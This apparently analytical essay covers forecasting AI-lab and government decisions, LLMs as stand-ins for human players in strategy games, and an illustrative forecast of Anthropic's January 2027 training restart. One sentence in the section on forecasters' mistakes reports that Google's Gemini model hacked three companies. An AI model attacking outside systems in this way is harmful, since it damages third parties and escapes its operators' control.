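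Dates are a particular weakness of such stories. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021, according to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). Impressively for the time, he predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China. But as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes, he expected the restrictions in mid-2024, and they came in late 2022. His estimate was more than a year and a half late for an event only 14 months away. A company that had planned its chip purchases around his date would have been unprepared.

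Other predictions about governments are still unresolved. The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) reviews a forecast that the American government would start a formal project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. The government had not started one by June 2026.

### Scenarios as a source of questions

A scenario can be useful even if it isn't a reliable forecast. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, recommends writing several scenarios and testing a proposed policy in each one. If the policy works in some scenarios and fails in others, forecasters should estimate the likelihood of the conditions that determine whether it works.

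Suppose a government plans to rely on labs to announce their own safety pauses. The plan works if labs announce a pause at once, but not if they wait for months, as Anthropic did after freezing changes to its training environments in April 2026. This difference suggests a question with a clear answer: if a leading lab halts training for safety reasons, will it say so within 30 days?

Giving odds on a whole scenario is much less useful. Convergence Analysis describes a study that listed 14 uncertain features of the future of AI, such as who leads and how fast progress is. Each feature had several possible values, giving more than 15 million combinations. Even a combination a thousand times as likely as the average would have only about a 1 in 15,000 chance.

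Convergence Analysis goes further and doubts that either experts or forecasters can reliably predict AI developments. That is a little too pessimistic. It cites a Brier score of 0.207 for Metaculus users on yes-or-no questions about AI, which is disappointing but better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Scenarios can help people choose which questions to ask, but forecasters still have to estimate the answers.

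### Language models as players

The most careful test of language models as stand-ins for people uses simple number games. In the original game, two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. The obvious choice is 20, but someone who expects the other player to choose 20 should choose 19. Someone who expects 19 should choose 18, and so on.

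Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, wrote ten prompts telling OpenAI's GPT-4o to reason to different depths. They adjusted the mixture of prompts until the model's choices resembled those of a group of fewer than 200 people who had played the original game. They checked the mixture on variants of that game, then tested it unchanged on new games. They varied the range of numbers, the bonus and the scoring rules to create 883,320 possible games, and drew 1,500 of them at random. The final sample had about 4,250 paid volunteers, who each played one game.

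The table shows how much more probability the mixture of prompts gave to people's actual choices, on average, than other forecasts did.

| Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the prompts | 1.54 |
| A model in which people reason to different depths | 1.48 |
| Equilibrium | 1.38 |
| The same probability for every option | 1.22 |

The last row is the most surprising. The mixture beat equilibrium by more than it beat random guessing, so random guessing must have beaten equilibrium, by a factor of about 1.13. This happened even though Manning and Horton had improved the equilibrium predictions by assuming that players choose at random a fifth of the time. Because the measure penalizes confident mistakes, equilibrium may still have picked the most popular choice more often than chance, but a forecaster who trusted it fully would have done badly.

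Most of the games also had more than one equilibrium. Manning and Horton considered only equilibria in which both players follow the same strategy. Of the 1,487 games they could solve, 467 had just one such equilibrium, and one game had 10,051. To make predictions, they needed an additional rule for choosing among the equilibria. A different rule might have produced different forecasts, and real disputes have no agreed rule for making this choice.

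The mixture's top choice matched what people did only 24% of the time, and one of its top three choices did so 53% of the time. Both rates are clearly better than chance. The games had roughly 5 to 20 options, so a random guess would have been right about 9% of the time, and one of three random guesses a little over 25% of the time.

Theory helped here in deciding what to put in the prompts. When Manning and Horton instead told the model to imitate historical figures or personality types, it sometimes matched people in one game but not in others. They preregistered their main comparisons, but not the one with the model of different reasoning depths. Both have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts the study's materials, so an independent replication would be welcome.

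### Models in the AI race

*Humans Are More Diverse* gives a reason not to replace people with an off-the-shelf model. Seven models played the race in which each company repeatedly chooses Safe or Unsafe development. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

The models differed from people more in their range of play than in their averages. The researchers sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns of play and found all 11 among the people. But 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three cautious patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Each model resembles only a few kinds of player, so running it a hundred times doesn't reproduce the variety among a hundred people.

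A model can also match the human average without making choices the way people do. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, almost the same rate as people. But the rival's last move, the best predictor of a person's next choice, was little help in predicting the model's.

Claude Opus 5's choices were closer to game theory's predictions than to people's choices at the two extremes of risk. It almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people changed their behaviour much less. An analyst who used this model to play a rival company could easily expect the company to respond to risk more consistently than real managers would.

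Changing the prompt had an even larger effect. The researchers wrote six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised a model's share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among human players, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. If an analyst describes a chief executive as cautious and the simulated executive then pauses, the result mostly reflects the analyst's description.

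It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The seven models above may have done better, but the researchers did not give them the same detailed test. They call their findings exploratory.

### From paid volunteers to a boardroom

Manning and Horton predicted what share of strangers would choose each option in a game that each of them played once. A board or cabinet makes a single decision after its members have talked, often for weeks, and they may know things that outsiders don't. If 60% of people would restrict a dangerous model, that figure is at best a starting probability for what a particular board will do, and the forecaster should adjust it for the board's members.

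Green's results carry over more easily because his participants talked to one another and had to settle conflicting interests. The British Steel managers' disagreement, for instance, closely resembles a lab's leaders arguing over a launch. But a written briefing gave his role-players nearly everything they needed. An accurate briefing on OpenAI in August 2026 would have had to include Astra's test results and the time engineers needed for repairs, and outsiders knew little about either.

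The procedure in *General Social Agents* may transfer to AI labs and governments better than its hit rates do. A researcher could adjust a set of simulated executives to fit Anthropic's past decisions, check them on OpenAI's, and only then use them for a new decision. This would be difficult because the two companies have made perhaps a few dozen major decisions, many of them in response to the same events. The training data of a model trained in 2026 also probably includes Newsom's veto of SB 1047, so asking the model to play him in September 2024 would mostly test its recall. Manning and Horton avoided this problem by inventing new games. To test a simulation on a real decision, the researcher would need a model whose training ended before the decision became public.

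A language model can also estimate a probability directly, without playing a role. An AI system has won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament on current events. This is better evidence of forecasting skill than a convincing simulation, since the questions have deadlines and the entrants don't know the answers. But the winner is the entrant with the best total score across many subjects. To learn whether such a system can predict the choices of labs and governments, someone would have to score the questions about those choices separately and compare the results with a simple base rate. The system would also be limited to published information, as Kalshi's traders were in June 2026.

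## What the cases share, and how to forecast the next decision

A forecaster has to judge which facts about a pending decision matter. The decisions that labs and governments made between 2023 and 2026 offer some guidance. For each one, the table lists the options, the evidence an observer could have used, and what the actor did.

| Decision | Main options | What structural theory implied | What the actor had said | Forecast on record | Choice |
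|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2026 | Finish safeguards, pause, use an exception, amend the policy | No long pause alone | It would pause if safeguards fell behind | Hubinger saw a substantial chance of a pause | Amended the policy |
| Training at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Carry on, halt some work, halt everything | Short or partial halts at most | OpenAI would slow down at its Critical level | 10–13% for any safety pause (Kalshi, June) | Both halted some work |
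| Anthropic's answer to the Pentagon | Accept, reword, refuse, withdraw | Compromise on wording | Two limits would stay | No market price before the choice | Refused |
| The government's response | Renegotiate, drop the contract, designate, compel | Any of the four | Hegseth threatened to designate or compel | 28% that the designation would last, priced afterwards (Astral Codex Ten) | Dropped the contract, designated, kept negotiating |
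| Washington on H200 chips | Ban, license, tax, allow | Sell older chips, or sell none | No clear promise | No probabilities | Licensed and taxed them |
| Beijing on H200 chips | Buy freely, limit, discourage, refuse | Buy to catch up, or refuse to avoid dependence | No clear promise | Nvidia planned deliveries by mid-February | Allowed limited purchases months later |
| Newsom on SB 1047, 2024 | Sign, veto, leave unsigned | A veto was likelier than usual | Noncommittal remarks | 75–77% for a veto (Manifold) | Vetoed |
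| Newsom on SB 53, 2025 | Sign, veto, leave unsigned | Depended on how much the industry's concessions had satisfied it | He had commissioned the report behind the bill | 75% that it would become law (Ball) | Signed |

The table can't show how often theory is right, because these decisions attracted attention for being unusual or disputed. Suppose labs decided whether to go ahead with 100 models and went ahead with 90. A theory that always predicted "go ahead" would be right 90% of the time, yet could be wrong about most of the decisions that made the news. The column on theory also benefits from hindsight.

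### Eliminating options is the easier task

Theory was better at ruling options out than at picking among those that remained. It gave good reason to dismiss a long pause by Anthropic alone, and to dismiss both a full release of OpenAI's Astra and a complete stop, but it did not single out what happened in either case.

This is a modest achievement. A forecaster who eliminated two of four options at random would keep the right one half the time, and would have a one in eight chance of doing so three times in a row.

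Theory could also rule out the wrong option. An analyst who considered only relative gains would have ruled out H200 sales, and one who thought the technology industry always got its way would have ruled out a signature on SB 53. In both cases, another structural argument supported the rejected option. An option should therefore stay on the list when structural arguments disagree about it.

### Which statements to believe

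The promises that were kept could do only limited harm to whoever made them. Anthropic could lose its Pentagon business and survive, and OpenAI could slow Astra for a few weeks. Keeping the pause pledge might have set Anthropic back by years. Whether a promise required stopping work seems to have mattered less, since OpenAI did stop some of its work on Astra, though perhaps not because of its promise.

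Labs can also keep a promise in part, as they did with the one about outside evaluators. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei listed evaluators with "employee-like access" among the practices Anthropic had already adopted. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. People could disagree about what counts as "employee-like", so a better question to forecast is whether an evaluator will be able to read a particular set of internal records by a particular date.

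Labs also did things they had never promised. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) said in September that admitting evaluators was the only step Anthropic would take alone, while slowing down always depended on others. That was a fair reading of Amodei's first essay, but eleven weeks later he announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed its next model. The blogger Alberto had concluded in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that a slowdown probably wouldn't happen because Trump and Xi opposed it. He was right that the governments would do little, but a company could slow down without their permission.

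Many of the forecasters' other mistakes came from listing options that left out partial or combined responses. They asked whether labs would pause, and the labs halted part of their work. The Pentagon combined several responses, and Beijing rationed chips instead of admitting or refusing them all. Secrecy was another problem. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed only in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. A forecast question about what happens inside a lab should therefore stay open for months after the event's deadline, so that the facts have time to come out.

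### One decision-maker or several

Newsom's decisions were the easiest to turn into good forecast questions. He decided alone, but he also had a legal deadline and a fixed list of options, and forecasters could look at thousands of earlier bills for comparison, so it is impossible to tell from these cases how much having a single decision-maker helped. A chief executive who decides almost alone can still postpone the choice or invent a new option.

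A forecaster has to know whether an outcome requires only one of several actors or all of them. If each of four labs independently has a 20% chance of halting some training, the chance that at least one will is 59%, and the chance that all four will is less than 0.2%. Labs respond to the same incidents, so the real figures would be closer together, but the difference would remain large. Kalshi's contract required only one lab to pause, whereas a large shipment of H200s required the consent of two governments. Officials within a government may also block or overrule one another, as they did over the November chip rule.

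### A procedure for the next decision

These cases suggest the following procedure.

1. Write down the options, including half-measures, and the resolution criteria. If the actor can do several things at once, ask a separate question about each.
2. Strike out only what the actor could not do without being stopped or ruined.
3. Find a base rate, even a poor one, and note how the past cases differ from this one.
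4. For each commitment, record what triggers it, what it would cost to keep and who can revise it. Check which document applies, because Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its RSP.
5. Identify the people who decide and anyone who can block them.
6. Rehearse the interaction by having people play those roles, ideally with more than one briefing.
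7. Compare the estimate with market prices, after reading the markets' terms. Looking at the price earlier makes it hard to form an independent estimate.
8. Record the odds, the date and what would change them.
9. Score the result, and keep the failures as well as the successes.

Most of this takes an afternoon. The rehearsal takes longer, so a forecaster short of time could search for similar cases instead. That method also did better than unaided judgement in Green's research.

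### Anthropic's choice in January 2027

Anthropic's next training run is a useful test because the company has published a date but can still change it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which gives the delay as "at least six weeks, from November to January". Anthropic may extend the delay and has not promised to start in January.

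If Anthropic had planned to start in November and the delay lasts exactly six weeks, a January start would fall between the 1st and the 11th. The start could then slip by nearly three more weeks and still fall in January.

The forecast needs four options:

- Anthropic starts pretraining the delayed model between 1 and 31 January.
- It delays again, past 31 January.
- It starts a smaller model for release in place of the delayed one.
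- It does something else, such as cancelling the model.

The definition of a smaller run matters because small experiments will almost certainly run in January whatever Anthropic decides. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale internal research will continue during the delay. If those experiments counted as a smaller run, the third option would almost certainly happen alongside one of the others.

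Outsiders can't see a training run begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would use the six weeks for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause. Both points are reasonable, but neither settles whether the pause would be real. A workable rule would be to resolve the forecast on a statement from Anthropic or an embedded evaluator, or a report by a major news organisation citing people with direct knowledge, published by 30 June 2027, and to void the forecast if none appeared. Infobae says evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, but the company can remove sensitive information, which might include the date of a training run.

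Theory rules out almost nothing here. Competition makes a delay of a year unlikely, but Anthropic could either wait another month or start training. Even cancellation is possible. Amodei considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find this out. The promise is therefore of little help in predicting what Anthropic will do in January, though cancellation over a few weeks of unfinished security work would be surprising in any case.

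The earlier pauses provide a rough base rate. OpenAI and Anthropic held up training work at least five times between April and September 2026, and four of those halts (80%) seem to have ended, or mostly ended, within about six weeks. OpenAI gave no end date for the fifth, its September pause. The labs seem to have said how long the halts lasted only afterwards, if at all, so the record gives some idea of how long repairs take but doesn't show whether a lab restarts when it said it would.

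Anthropic had named a date for a few of its product launches. In June 2024, it said it would release Claude 3.5 Haiku and the larger Claude 3.5 Opus later that year. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* reported in December that Haiku had come out in October, but Opus had not appeared and the words "later this year" were gone from Anthropic's website. Anthropic had therefore done what it said for one of the two models. But the article also cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training Opus and was using it to improve a smaller model. If so, a forecaster who inferred from the missing release that Anthropic had not trained Opus would have been wrong.

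Anthropic can easily use or ignore the extension clause. The clause applies when the company is dissatisfied with its progress on security and alignment, and Anthropic has not published the standard it wants to reach. Another delay would put the company further behind in the race, and Amodei could avoid that by deciding that the progress was good enough.

The RSP probably won't force Anthropic to wait either. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic recently said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The RSP's promise to delay might then apply if Anthropic also had a clear lead, but Amodei describes a close race, which suggests it doesn't.

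Amodei's judgement matters most, but he relies on the security and alignment teams to tell him how the work is going. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and is moving over 100 more people to safety and security work, which should speed up the repairs. Business Today reports that the dozens who moved earlier came partly from the pretraining team, so Anthropic may also have fewer people available to start a large training run.

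Investors may have made an extension easier. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. But that day, according to Business Standard, the company also disclosed that its unreleased models had helped develop a new algorithm relevant to encryption, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

A rehearsal could put one player in Amodei's role, others in charge of security, pretraining and finance, and another in Google's role. Half the groups would learn that Google had released a much stronger model on 5 January, and the other half would get the same briefing without that news. Comparing their decisions would give a rough idea of how much a rival's release matters. Such a release is realistic, since Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap the day before Amodei's essay appeared. The organisers might also include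 a legislator, because Lotz notes that power will soon shift in Washington and calls for restrictions on AI are growing. Another delay could help Amodei make the case for his proposed speed limit.

No prediction market seems to have listed the January question by the end of November, so there is no market price to check the estimate against.

### Putting odds on it

The following odds are illustrative and depend on three invented inputs. The first is a 65% chance that Anthropic will be satisfied with its security and alignment work in time for a January start. This is lower than the 80% base rate because protecting model weights from capable attackers is probably harder than repairing a training environment. The second is an 85% chance that Anthropic will start in January if it is satisfied, which allows for ordinary technical delays. The third is a 15% chance that it will start anyway if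 it isn't satisfied.

The probability of a January start is then 0.65 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 0.15, or about 61%. The other three options share the remaining 39%. Suppose another delay gets 77% of that 39%, a smaller run 15%, and anything else 8%.

| Inputs | Starts in January | Delays again | Starts a smaller model | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 61% | 30% | 6% | 3% |
| Chance of satisfaction falls from 65% to 45% | 47% | 41% | 8% | 4% |
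| Chance of starting while dissatisfied rises from 15% to 40% | 69% | 24% | 5% | 2% |

A serious break-in at Anthropic in December might justify the second row, and a much stronger model from Google might justify the third. The forecaster should write down such events and the size of the change now, to avoid explaining away bad news later. A change in wording on Anthropic's website would also deserve attention, given what happened to Opus.

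If Anthropic starts in January, the forecast of 61%, 30%, 6% and 3% will have a Brier score of about 0.06. If it delays again, the score will be about 0.22, slightly worse than the 0.19 for putting 25% on each option. The forecaster should score the 65% separately if Anthropic says whether it was satisfied. If the company starts on time but admits that the security work is unfinished, the main forecast will score well even though most of the reasoning behind it was wrong.
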